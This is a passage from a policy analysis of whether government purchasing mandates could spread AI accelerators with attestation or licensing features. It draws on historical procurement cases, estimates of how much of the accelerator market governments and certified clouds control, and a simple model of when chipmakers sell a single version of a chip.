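Causation might have run the other way if fleet managers sent their flex-fuel cars to counties that already had E85. To address this, Corts used the size of each county's whole government fleet, because a county with a big fleet tends to receive more flex-fuel vehicles under a mandate whether or not it has E85 pumps. The relationship held when he used only the variation in flex-fuel vehicle numbers that fleet size explained. He also controlled for factors including population, income, politics, petrol prices and the density of filling stations. Using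 fleet size answers the most obvious objection, though counties with large government fleets could still differ in some way that he did not record.

Corts showed that the mandate attracted fuel sellers, but his data could not show whether private drivers then bought more flex-fuel vehicles. Shriver later estimated that subsidising E85 stations in well-chosen places can raise sales of these vehicles, and that the first station in an area needs about 300 of them nearby to make a profit.

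The mandates had a poor record of getting agencies to use alternative fuel. A 1992 law required federal agencies to buy alternative-fuel vehicles for 75% of their light-duty fleets but did not require them to use the fuel, according to The Dish's *The Flex-Fuel Debacle* (2008). Many of the vehicles went to places with no suitable stations and ran on petrol. A later rule required agencies to use the fuel as well, but Government Fleet reported that most federal vehicles in Virginia could not comply because the state's only E85 pumps were at the Pentagon and two other military sites.

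Corts gives two reasons why the policy was unusually easy. Flex-fuel cars work without E85, so agencies could buy them before the pumps existed. The flex-fuel version of a model also typically cost the same as the ordinary one. If the cars had needed a special fuel, agencies would have had to build private depots, as often happens with natural-gas buses, and the public would have gained no new pumps.

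### What separates the successes from the failures

The table compares the six cases with attestation and with the operating licence, which would slow or stop a chip once its permission to run lapsed.

| Case | Cost of the feature | Value to private buyers | Easy to sell a separate version? | Did the rule enforce use? | Rival standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper | High | Negative for most, because police held a key | Yes | No | Free encryption software |
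| GOSIP | Extra software and training | Low, with few products and users | Yes | No | TCP/IP, which won |
| IPv6 | Low in new hardware, higher to run two protocols | Low until addresses ran short | Possible, with little to gain | Barely in 2008, more later | IPv4, still in use |
| Energy Star computers | Very low | Lower electricity bills | Possible, with little to gain | Partly, by shipping it switched on | No strong one |
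| LEED buildings | About $30,000 in design and paperwork for a typical project, plus any building costs | Higher rents | Yes, building by building | Yes, for design but not energy use | Energy Star for buildings |
| Flex-fuel vehicles | Usually none | A choice of fuel, if a pump is nearby | Yes | Weakly | Petrol |
| Attestation | Low, already in some chips | Protection for data and models | Yes, through software settings | Possible with daily checks | Each chipmaker's own system |
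| Operating licence | Unknown | Negative for most | Yes, unless it is fixed in hardware | Possible, because the chip stops | Chips without a licence |

The outcomes best match how much each product was worth to private buyers. Energy Star and LEED saved or earned money for people whom the mandate did not bind. IPv6 spread once companies needed addresses. Clipper was a disadvantage for most buyers, and neither captive demand nor the right to export could make up for it. There are only six cases, and they differ in many ways, so this pattern does not prove that value to private buyers caused the outcomes.

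Private buyers sometimes followed a government mandate even when suppliers could sell them a separate version. Developers could easily build ordinary office blocks alongside LEED ones, yet private LEED construction still grew. Low cost did not guarantee that private buyers would follow, as IPv6 shows.

Established rivals were a bigger obstacle. OSI, IPv6 and Clipper all had to replace something that already worked, and most users could avoid switching. LEED and Energy Star, by contrast, were introduced before their markets had settled on a standard.

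Enforcing use mattered most where a feature becomes useful only when others have it too. An agency that bought OSI software but ran TCP/IP gave its suppliers and partners no reason to learn OSI. Enforcement did not have to be complete. Many government flex-fuel cars never used E85, but enough of those in the Midwest apparently did to make a pump worth installing. Similarly, buyers often left FIPS 140 and TPM features off until somebody gave them a reason to turn them on.

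### Where governed accelerators fit

Attestation resembles Energy Star in that recent GPUs already support it, a firmware check costs little, and private customers also benefit. The 1993 order is also a precedent for requiring chipmakers to ship GPUs with attestation switched on.

A mandate for governed AI chips could also repeat the problem with the IPv6 mandate. If the rule accepted a single demonstration, an agency could pass and never check a chip again. OMB would have learned more in 2008 if it had asked what share of each agency's traffic used IPv6. The equivalent measure for AI chips is the share of an agency's computing jobs that run on chips that have recently passed a check.

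Location reporting to a regulator and operating licences are closer to Clipper. They mainly serve someone other than the buyer, and a single flaw like the one Blaze found could ruin their credibility. CNAS's idea of rewarding such features with easier exports is much the same bargain the government offered in 1993. But chipmakers have more to gain from it, because a phone company could leave out strong encryption and still sell its phones abroad, whereas export limits apply to the accelerator itself. A dissatisfied customer also can't download a replacement for a GPU the way people could download PGP, although a foreign buyer with access to Chinese accelerators does have an alternative.

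GOSIP shows the risk of specifying a design before anyone has built it. An agency that required a guarantee processor, the add-on chip in the flexHEG proposal, would be ordering something no supplier sells. If the rule also allowed ordinary accelerators, agencies would buy those, as they bought TCP/IP. It would be safer to require functions that current products have and add new ones after a successful trial.

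The two mandates whose effects have been measured, in California and the Midwest, worked by creating business for architects and filling stations. A mandate for governed accelerators might work the same way, by creating business for independent verifiers, testing laboratories and companies that write software to read attestation reports. Private buyers currently have few of these to choose from besides the chipmaker's own service. If agencies had to pay an independent verifier for every accelerator they used, that verifier could sell the same service to banks and AI developers at little extra cost.

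Attestation also has the advantage that Corts saw in flex-fuel cars. A GPU that can attest runs ordinary jobs without a verifier, so agencies can buy it before verifiers exist. A chip that needs a licence to run would be more like a natural-gas bus, because no one could use it until someone set up a reliable licensing service.

Simcoe and Toffel note that when supply cannot expand, government purchases may take goods away from other customers. If a chipmaker could produce only a limited number of governed accelerators, a large federal order would leave fewer for private buyers. Simcoe and Toffel also point out that a sharp threshold can encourage suppliers to do just enough to pass, and that a government may lock a market into a standard that companies wrote to head off stricter rules. A mandate that adopted one chipmaker's attestation system wholesale would risk that kind of lock-in.

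The government could find out whether a mandate for accelerators was working only if it planned the measurement in advance. GSA could record how many private customers in each cloud region use attestation, then introduce the requirement in some regions a year before the others. If private use then grew faster in the early regions, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of spillover. Providers would have to report the figures, and GSA would have to choose the early regions without regard to existing demand, ideally at random. If the requirement began everywhere at once, researchers would face the problem they have with Energy Star computers, where the feature spread but nobody can tell how much of the spread the government caused.

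## How much of the accelerator market do governments and certified clouds control?

American and European governments own about 1% of the world's AI accelerators. Cloud regions reserved for government work may take another 1–5% of new chips over the next few years. The four large cloud companies that hold government certification own about 60%, but governments pay for only a small part of what those companies run. A purchasing mandate could therefore apply directly to a few per cent of the market. It would affect most of the market only if the certified companies put compliant chips throughout their fleets.

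These are estimates, since neither governments nor chipmakers publish a full count. The government figures leave out China, whose state buyers follow different rules.

### The size of the market

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates chip sales from company revenue, reported prices and analysts' figures. Its estimates by model and quarter for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei add up to about 7.7 million accelerators sold in the first three quarters of 2025. At that rate, full-year sales would be about 10.2 million.

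Because chips differ in speed, Epoch counts them in H100-equivalents as well as in units, dividing each model's peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. A Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5 and AMD's older MI250X as about 0.2. Companies were buying about 12.9 million H100-equivalents a year in 2025. The world's total stock had passed 15 million by January 2026 (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*) and was around 20 million by May (You, 2026, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*).

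The high end of most ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is about twice the low end. Epoch is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon. It counts chips when suppliers deliver them, which can be months before anyone switches them on, and it doesn't subtract retired ones. The 8-bit measure also undervalues government supercomputers, because laboratories built many of them for physics simulations that need more precise arithmetic.

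### Machines that governments own

Most of the accelerators that Western governments are known to own are in research supercomputers. The operators of the largest ones publish their size.

| Owner | Largest machines | Accelerators (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| US Energy Department | El Capitan, Frontier, Aurora | 146,000 |
| European Union and member states | JUPITER, Leonardo, LUMI, MareNostrum 5 | 54,000 |
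| Britain | Isambard-AI, Dawn | 6,500 |

That makes about 207,000 accelerators. If each were as powerful as an H100, they would make up 1.0% of the world's capacity in May 2026 (207,000 ÷ 20 million). Adjusting for the older chips' lower performance reduces the share to about 0.8%.

The Energy Department has since ordered much larger systems. In October 2025 it announced Solstice, with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, and Equinox, with 10,000, both for Argonne National Laboratory. Their 110,000 GPUs equal 1.1% of a year's accelerator sales at the 2025 rate of 10.2 million. By computing capacity the share is about 2%, because a Blackwell is roughly twice as powerful as the average accelerator sold that year. If installation takes two years, the annual share is half that.

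Some of these may not count as government purchases. Solstice is a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle that relies partly on industry investment. Officials said the companies would supply equipment and capital for Lux and Discovery, two AMD machines at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and share the computing time with the department. Anyone drafting a mandate would have to decide whether it covers a company's machine on a government site.

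Two well-known American programmes add little to the count because most of the chips they use are already in it. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, directs the Energy Department to link its laboratories' supercomputers and cloud resources into one platform for AI-assisted science. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, which the National Science Foundation began in January 2024, gives researchers time on federal supercomputers and donated time on commercial clouds.

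A permanent NAIRR would still be small compared with Nvidia's sales. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, so it takes in the equivalent of that six-year budget roughly every two days.

Europe's plans are more ambitious. Its AI factories are mostly new or upgraded supercomputers with support for researchers and start-ups, and several are at the sites in the table. The planned gigafactories would have about 100,000 advanced chips each, so the seven now planned would need 700,000. If they opened evenly over four years, they would take 175,000 chips a year, or 1.7% of 2025 sales. But private investors are supposed to provide much of the money, and the market will probably be far larger by then. Britain aims to expand its public research computing twentyfold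 by 2030. Twenty times the 6,500 accelerators in the table would be 130,000, which is under 1% of the world's capacity in May 2026.

Published figures miss most classified purchases and many small ones, but the federal budget sets a rough ceiling. The US government spends roughly $100 billion a year on information technology, mostly to keep existing systems running. Even if a tenth of that went on accelerators, the $10 billion would be 2.3% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which is now running at about $430 billion a year. Adding this to the known machines gives an upper estimate of about 3%. The lower estimate of 0.5% allows for the possibility that the market is outgrowing the public machines.

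Nvidia's "sovereign AI" business appears to be a much larger source of demand, but it would be captive only where a government had attached conditions to its funding. Epoch AI reports that it made up 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, which is about $29 billion when applied to the $193.7 billion in Nvidia's *Segment Information* for the year to January 2026. Epoch calls "sovereign AI" a marketing term without a clear definition, and in practice it covers computing projects that governments outside the United States champion but companies generally own. Nvidia has named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain as the main locations. A US purchasing mandate wouldn't bind any of these projects.

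### Clouds reserved for government work

The largest announced investment in government-only computing is Amazon's, at up to $50 billion. The company will add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity to its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, with construction starting in 2026. The data centres will use both Nvidia's chips and Amazon's own Trainium accelerators.

Amazon hasn't published the number of chips, but it can be estimated from the power or the money. The first two estimates below assume that every chip is an Nvidia B300, a recent Blackwell model.

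- **Power for computing equipment only:** Epoch estimates that a B300 uses 2,258 watts once its share of the server and network is included. 1.3 billion watts ÷ 2,258 = about 576,000 chips.
- **Power for the whole building:** Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts a data centre's total draw at roughly twice the rated power of its chips, which is 1,400 watts for a B300. 1.3 billion ÷ 2,800 = about 464,000 chips.
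- **Money:** If Amazon spends the full $50 billion and half of it goes on accelerators at $43,000 each, it could buy about 581,000. The half is an assumption, while the price is Epoch's.

The three results are fairly close. If construction takes four years, Amazon would install about 115,000 to 145,000 B300s a year, or 1.1–1.4% of sales at the 2025 rate. Its share of the computing capacity sold would be about twice as large. If Amazon used only its Trainium2 chips, the same power could run about 1.3 million of them, which together would have roughly a quarter less computing capacity than the lower B300 estimate.

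The share is similar when measured by spending on whole data centres. Amazon's $50 billion includes buildings and power equipment, so it should be compared with companies' total spending on AI infrastructure, which Epoch AI describes as approaching $1 trillion a year. Over four years, Amazon's investment would average $12.5 billion a year, or about 1.25% of that total.

Comparing power figures overstates the project's share of the world's AI computing. Amazon's 1.3 gigawatts is at most 13% of the more than 10 gigawatts that The Decoder reports the world's AI chips needed in January 2026, but Epoch's power totals count only the chips, and the data centres around them draw about twice as much. Amazon will also add its capacity over several years, while Epoch finds that the world's computing capacity has been more than tripling every year.

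Microsoft, Google and Oracle do not publish the number of accelerators they reserve for government work. If the three together built as much for government as Amazon, government-only regions would take about 2–6% of new capacity at the 2025 rate. The market has grown since then, and Amazon promised only "up to" $50 billion, so 1–5% is a more reasonable estimate.

Some of this computing will serve companies. Amazon's announcement mentions the "supporting industrial base" as well as federal agencies, and defence contractors already use government cloud regions. A rule for a whole region would also apply to the chips contractors rent there.

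### The fleets of certified companies

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are the five largest hyperscalers, the companies with the biggest fleets of data centres. Epoch AI estimates that they owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Meta has no cloud division, so it has no certified cloud fleet, and its share has to be subtracted from the 71% when estimating how much certified clouds control.

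Epoch estimates that Meta accounted for 11–13% of Nvidia's data-centre sales, and Nvidia's chips provide a little over 60% of the world's capacity, so Meta's share of world capacity is about 7–8%. Meta also buys AMD chips, which might bring its share to 10%. Subtracting Meta's 7–10% from the five companies' 71% leaves about 61–64% for the other four.

New sales in 2025 give nearly the same answer. Google's and Amazon's own chips made up 29% of the computing capacity that Epoch counted in the first three quarters, and Nvidia's made up 62%. Epoch's estimates suggest that Microsoft bought about 21% of Nvidia's output, Amazon and Google 9% each, and Oracle 7–8%, for a combined 46.5%. The four companies' share of new capacity was therefore

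29% + (46.5% × 62%) = 58%,

before counting AMD chips. Allowing for errors in these inputs, their share is probably between 55% and 65%.

Epoch puts capital spending in 2025 at about $110 billion for Microsoft, $90 billion for Google and $35 billion for Oracle, with Amazon spending more than any of them. Microsoft's 21% share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the year to January 2026 would be about $41 billion. Around 84% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue came from computing products and the rest from networking. At an average of $40,000 per Blackwell GPU, the computing portion of Microsoft's share would have bought about 850,000 GPUs in one year, more than Amazon is likely to install for the US government over its whole programme.

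Other certified companies would add to the total. CoreWeave, the largest of the newer cloud companies that specialise in AI, had about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 5–6% of the world's capacity. If its whole fleet were certified, the total could approach two-thirds.

But ownership differs from use. Epoch counts a rented chip under the cloud company rather than the customer, so much of the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic use appears under Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Microsoft also rents capacity from smaller clouds and passes it on to its own customers. Google uses many of its accelerators for its own products, such as search and advertising, so agencies' work may never run on those chips.

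| Group | Estimated share | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| Government-owned machines | About 1% (0.5–3%) | World capacity in 2026, with an allowance for undisclosed purchases |
| Government-only cloud regions | 1–5% | New capacity each year, at roughly the 2025 rate |
| All accelerators of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle | About 60% (55–65%) | World capacity at the end of 2025 |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some chips twice. The four companies' fleets include the government-only regions and any machine that Oracle owns at a national laboratory.

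### Is Nvidia's customer base spreading out?

Nvidia depends on a few very large customers. One direct customer provided 22% of its revenue in the year to January 2026, and another provided 14%. The year before, its three largest direct customers provided 12%, 11% and 11%. A direct customer can be a server maker that builds machines for several cloud companies, so the 22% may not have come from a single cloud company. Nvidia lists public-sector bodies among its indirect customers, who buy through other companies, but gives no figure for them.

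More of Nvidia's growth now comes from customers other than hyperscalers. Nvidia's quarterly figures show that hyperscalers provided 69% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2025. A year later their share was 56%, or $60.1 billion out of $107.6 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia's hyperscale category covers public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, so it includes Meta.

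Government purchases are part of the remaining $47.5 billion. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in August that this part of the business covered sovereign projects, regional AI clouds, companies' own sites and "air-gap" data centres, which have no connection to outside networks (quoted in Fortune, 2026). She expected it to provide roughly half of data-centre sales. Nvidia doesn't publish how much of that revenue comes from governments.

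The shift makes certification slightly less powerful. A rule covering every chip at the four certified companies would reach a smaller share of Nvidia's new sales today than in late 2025. Direct government purchases also become a smaller share if budgets stay flat. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose by 110% in the year to October 2026, so an agency that spent the same amount on its chips in both years would account for less than half its earlier share of that revenue.

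### From main customer to minor one

The economist John Tilton found that defence buyers took practically all the integrated circuits made in the United States in 1962, when the technology was new. The guidance computers of the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo spacecraft needed thousands of these chips, at about $50 each. By 1968 the average price was just over $2, companies were putting the chips in commercial computers, and the defence share had fallen to 37%. Common estimates put the US military's share of the whole chip market at 1–2% today.

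According to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024), the Pentagon once set the pace of innovation in the chip industry, but leading chip companies now do not seek its business and sometimes avoid it. The report calls the Pentagon "an unappealing customer" and attributes this to small orders, long development times, complicated purchasing procedures, strict security requirements and export restrictions.

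A chapter of the same study, *Reducing Barriers to Sustainable and Resilient Semiconductor Production*, concludes that the Pentagon buys so few chips that it is in a weak position to make demands on an industry that relies on mass production. The committee advised the Pentagon to become a "fast follower" that adopts commercial chips as soon as they are available. It also told the Pentagon to give up some of the security controls it has traditionally required, because a factory that worked mainly for the military could not stay at the leading edge. A mandate for governed accelerators would instead add a security requirement.

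The comparison is inexact because the committee was partly concerned with custom chips for weapons, which factories have to make in small batches. Agencies buy the same accelerators as private companies, so the Pentagon's low volumes would weaken its position mainly if it wanted a function that those chips lack.

### Why the largest share is the hardest to command

An agency can set almost any lawful condition on the machines it owns, but it owns very few. The government is only one of the certified cloud companies' many customers, and its contracts are small compared with what those companies invest. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion until 2028. That averages at most about $1.6 billion a year for all four. Their combined capital spending in 2025 was at least $345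 billion, more than 200 times as much. Counting other federal contracts narrows the gap but still leaves it very large.

This limits the extra cost the companies would accept for their whole fleets. They spent about $90 billion on Nvidia's data-centre products in the year to January 2026. A feature that raised the price of all these products by 1% would have cost them $900 million, and one that raised it by 5% would have cost $4.5 billion, nearly three times the yearly average of the Pentagon contract. At 5%, they would probably buy chips with the feature only for the separate pool of machines that FedRAMP's rules let them keep for federal work.

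Some of these companies also design the chips. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds about 25% of the computing capacity sold since 2022, and that about three-quarters of Google's capacity comes from its own TPUs. The other hyperscalers rely mainly on Nvidia, though Amazon also makes large numbers of Trainium chips, and Epoch AI notes that Meta and Microsoft have smaller chip programmes. Google's and Amazon's designs made up 45%, by number, of the accelerators Epoch AI counted in the first three quarters of 2025.

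If Nvidia added a governance mechanism that Google disliked, Google could run more of its work on TPUs. If a rule required the mechanism on TPUs too, regulators would have to negotiate with a company that designs the chip, owns the data centre and sells the service to agencies. One advantage is that Google could add a feature to its next TPU without persuading an outside supplier.

A provider can also decline government work. In 2018, after employee protests, Google chose not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. That October it withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, and the Pentagon continued without it. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles and that it lacked some of the required certifications.

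The agencies would find it much harder to leave the providers. Amazon alone counts more than 11,000 government agencies as customers, though not all are American. Moving an agency's software and data to another cloud can take years, and very few companies can host secret material. If all four companies refused a condition on their accelerators, agencies would have to drop it, grant waivers or rely on the few machines they own.

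A joint refusal is unlikely, though, because the companies compete hard for government customers. Google returned to military cloud work and won a place on the 2022 contract. In 2025 it agreed to supply its Gemini AI service to federal agencies for 47 cents per agency, which suggests it values those customers for more than their immediate revenue. The government's best chance is to get one provider to accept the condition, then send new work there, so the others lose business until they accept it too.

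## When would a chipmaker sell every buyer the version the government requires?

A chipmaker would sell every buyer the required version if private buyers wanted the feature, or if their dislike of it cost the company less than keeping a second version. How much governments buy matters mainly earlier, when the company decides whether to develop the feature. A second version can be as simple as different firmware, so even mild dislike among private buyers could lead the company to sell them chips with the feature switched off.

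### Two decisions

Suppose a chipmaker sells N accelerators in one generation, and captive buyers take a share g of them. Developing the feature costs D. Complying with the mandate earns the company an extra profit of m on each captive sale, after paying for the feature. It develops the feature if

g × N × m > D

The size of m depends on what agencies would do if the chipmaker didn't offer a compliant chip. If they would buy from a competitor, m is the whole profit on the sale. If they would get a waiver and buy the chipmaker's ordinary chip, m is close to zero.

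The company then decides what to sell everyone else. Including the feature costs c per chip and changes what a private buyer will pay by v, which is negative if the buyer would pay to avoid it. Leaving the feature out saves the company c − v on each private sale, but it then has to maintain a second version at a total cost of F. It sells one version to everyone if

F > (1 − g) × N × (c − v)

### A worked example

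All figures here are illustrative. The chipmaker sells 5 million accelerators, of which captive buyers take 5% and private buyers take the other 4.75 million. The feature costs $20 per chip. If private buyers would pay $100 per chip to avoid the feature, the right-hand side is 4.75 million × ($20 + $100) = $570 million. A firmware switch costs far less, so the company sells two versions. If private buyers would instead pay $30 extra per chip for the feature, the right-hand side is −$47.5 million. The company then makes money by including the feature, so it sells that version to every buyer.

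The company still pays for a feature's circuits when the feature is switched off. If the full $20 per chip goes to circuits, leaving them unused in 4.75 million chips costs $95 million. Suppose the second firmware version costs another $5 million, while designing a separate chip without the circuits would cost $150 million. The table shows the company's total cost for each way of serving private buyers.

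| What private buyers get | They would pay $100 to avoid it | They don't care | They would pay $30 for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature switched on | $570 million | $95 million | A gain of $47.5 million |
| Circuits included, feature switched off | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| A separate chip without the circuits | $150 million | $150 million | $150 million |

The company would switch the feature from "on" to "off" if v fell below about −$1, meaning that the average buyer would pay slightly more than a dollar to avoid it on a GPU that sells for around $40,000.

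When private buyers disagree about the feature, the company can also do better by letting each of them choose. Suppose half would pay $100 for the feature and the other half would pay $100 to avoid it. The average is zero, so by the table, the company should switch it on for everyone. If it let buyers choose instead, it would earn about $237 million from those who want the feature and spend $100 million on the circuits and the second firmware version.

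### What a larger captive share changes

To show how captive share affects both decisions, the next table assumes a development cost of $300 million. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes a three-year public programme of about $30 million to develop verification hardware far enough for industry to take over. The table's figure is higher because turning a prototype into a product would cost a chipmaker more.

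| Captive share | Captive chips | Extra profit needed on each to recover $300 million | Cost of switching the feature on for private buyers who would pay $100 to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50,000 | $6,000 | $594 million |
| 5% | 250,000 | $1,200 | $570 million |
| 20% | 1 million | $300 | $480 million |
| 60% | 3 million | $100 | $240 million |

Raising the captive share from 1% to 20% gives a chipmaker 20 times the captive sales to pay for development, but it reduces the cost of including the disliked feature in every chip by only about a fifth. If the certified cloud companies had to use compliant chips throughout their fleets, the captive share would be roughly 60%. Even then, a firmware switch would be cheaper than imposing the feature on the remaining buyers.

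At a captive share of 5%, the necessary $1,200 is 3% of the price of a $40,000 GPU, and a chipmaker would spend that to keep an agency's order. So a fairly small captive demand could pay for a moderately expensive feature, provided agencies refused to buy chips without it.

A mandate makes the most difference to private buyers when they want a feature, but not enough to pay for its development. Without a mandate, the company in the example would build the feature only if all its customers paid at least $80 more per chip: $20 for the feature and $60 to recover the development cost. With a mandate, captive buyers cover the development cost, and private buyers get the feature switched on as long as v is above about −$1. If v is above $80, the company would build the feature even without a mandate.

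IFP describes one feature in that middle range, hardware that can prove how a company trained or tested a model. It argues that AI developers, data-centre companies and their customers would all benefit from this hardware, but that the industry is unlikely to develop it alone. If IFP is right about the benefits, captive demand could be an alternative to its public research programme.

### Nvidia's chips for China

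Nvidia has repeatedly made separate versions of its chips for a market with its own rules. According to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022), Nvidia confirmed in November 2022 that it was offering Chinese customers the A800, the first reported American chip designed to comply with that year's export controls. eeNews Europe reported that the A800 appeared to be compatible with Nvidia's A100 but exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. Nvidia said customers could not reprogram it to exceed the legal limit.

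Nvidia did the same with the next generation. It cut the H100's link speed by about half to make the H800, which Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent used, according to Data Center Dynamics. Buyers elsewhere still got the faster chips. Those customers would have paid a lot to avoid the required slower link, so the formula correctly predicts two versions.

NVIDIA (2025) reported sales of $4.6 billion for the H20, a later chip for China, in the quarter to 27 April 2025, about 12% of its data-centre revenue. That is a much larger share than Western governments appear to buy directly. Chinese demand was enough for Nvidia to make a special version, but customers elsewhere did not have to accept the same limits.

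The H20 also shows that a separate version can be risky. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the chip to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and saved only about $1 billion by reusing materials. Matthew Bryson, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, told Fortune (2025) that customers elsewhere would choose something better than the leftover chips, and that a big discount could take sales from Nvidia's better chips.

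Nvidia has nevertheless kept adapting products to China. *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip* (Liu) reports that the company planned to start small shipments of another chip tailored to Chinese customers by the end of 2026. Nvidia also sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation products in China in the quarter to 25 October, but has since stopped shipping them (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Beijing had restricted imports of the H200, the Hopper chip that Washington had approved, and around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong. The H200 is a standard product, so buyers in other countries could use those chips if Washington allowed the resale.

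A chipmaker selling governed accelerators to agencies could avoid most of the risk of unsellable stock that came with the H20. If the government version differed only in firmware, the company could switch the governance feature off in unsold chips and sell them to anyone. Keeping a second version would then be cheaper, and the company would be less likely to sell the governed version to every buyer.

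Export law prohibited Nvidia from selling its faster chips to China, whereas a purchasing mandate wouldn't prohibit any private sale. Most buyers also care far more about link speed than about avoiding a firmware check. The versions Nvidia made for China are therefore good evidence that chipmakers will make special products for one market, but weaker evidence that they would do so over a feature private buyers barely notice.

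### A root of trust that cloud companies wanted

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip designers can add to their own products. AMD, Google and Microsoft announced it in 2022, and Nvidia joined soon afterwards. According to SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, Microsoft and Google had each wanted a different root of trust in their own chips and in those they bought. AMD seems to have combined their requests so that it could support one design for both companies.

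After talking to engineers working on Caliptra, SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require it in all the processors, network chips and storage controllers supplied to their data centres. This would amount to a private purchasing mandate, which the companies could enforce without publishing a regulation or considering waivers. Together, they buy about 30% of Nvidia's data-centre products.

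Sharing the work reduced the development cost for each company. Anyone can use the design free of charge, and the four founding companies settle major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). (CHIPS Alliance is the open-source hardware group that hosts the project.)

The cost per chip is tiny. Caliptra's specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2024) gives its size as about a quarter of a square millimetre, which would be about 0.03% of Nvidia's 814-square-millimetre H100. It works mainly during start-up and updates, so it has no measurable effect on the chip's efficiency. A later version with more functions has about 1.64 million logic gates, 62% of them for cryptography and handling keys (Bryankel, 2025, *Caliptra 2.1*). The $20 in the example is therefore very generous for a root of trust.

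Caliptra also benefits buyers by letting a machine's owner ensure that only authorised firmware updates reach the chip. Microsoft linked Caliptra's launch to growing demand for confidential computing. The project is still adding functions for buyers. The CHIPS Alliance (2026) programme for an October industry summit included a Google and AMD session on letting data-centre operators and their tenants install their own identity certificates on hardware, independently of the manufacturer's.

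Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server products. Bryankel, who works at Microsoft, describes "broad adoption", and ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* also finds that cloud companies are increasingly using it. None of these sources gives the number of chips that use it.

Government rules seem to have played a secondary part in Caliptra's success. In the 2026 summit programme, engineers from Samsung called FIPS compliance an increasingly critical requirement and planned to discuss how a Caliptra component could pass the tests. Public standards can therefore influence a product that private buyers asked for. But Caliptra was also cheap, wanted by large customers and simpler to maintain as a single design, so we can't tell from its success which of these advantages mattered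 most.

### Who pays for confidential computing without a mandate?

Some of the security requirements set by Apple, a private buyer, go beyond any federal purchasing rule. In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests too complex for a phone, from its own data centres to Google Cloud. Nvidia says the service uses its Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company keeps a tamper-evident record of all the Google hardware in the service. For parts that could leak users' data if compromised, Apple bases attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent suppliers.

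AI companies are also selling this kind of protection to businesses. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, now offers a version of its Model Vault service in which neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can read a customer's data, according to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026). The launch followed public disputes over what data OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had accessed and kept. In November OpenAI said it was testing private inference, which uses the same type of hardware protection (Miller, 2026, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*).

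AI developers have another reason to want the version the government requires. CNAS notes that leading developers have asked for better physical security and confidential computing to protect their models and algorithms. A business customer might also want proof that it is getting the model it paid for. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) points out that an AI company could quietly substitute a cheaper model and customers would have no reliable way to tell.

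It is harder to say how common this demand is. A survey of more than 600 IT leaders by the research firm IDC found that 75% of organisations were adopting confidential computing (Linux Foundation, *New Study Finds Confidential Computing Emerging as a Strategic Imperative*, 2025). Only 18% had it in production, and the other 57% were running pilots (CENSUS, *Operationalizing Confidential Computing*). An industry group that promotes the technology sponsored the study (Bues, *Unlocking the Future of Data Security*, 2025), and the people surveyed worked with confidential or regulated data, so the share among all businesses is probably lower.

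Usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI providers, suggest a much smaller market, at least among its customers. OpenRouter handles roughly 25 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. According to Miller, specialist providers of private inference carry 0.5% or less of them. This leaves out Apple's service and companies that deal directly with a cloud provider, so it isn't an estimate for the whole industry. But most OpenRouter customers evidently choose providers for reasons other than privacy.

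Customers also lose some performance. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises up to 98% of normal performance with the protection on. A 2% loss on a $40,000 GPU is worth $800, and the 10% loss that Asad and Grunseid measured in some training is worth $4,000. If Nvidia imposed the $800 loss on 4.75 million chips whose owners didn't want the protection, they would lose $3.8 billion in total.

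Nvidia's choice fits the formula well. It builds confidential computing into the hardware of its Blackwell data-centre GPUs, as it explains in a technical post, but lets customers decide whether to use it. Private demand was enough for Nvidia to include the circuits in all of these chips, but not for it to make the protected mode the default.

### What the formula leaves out

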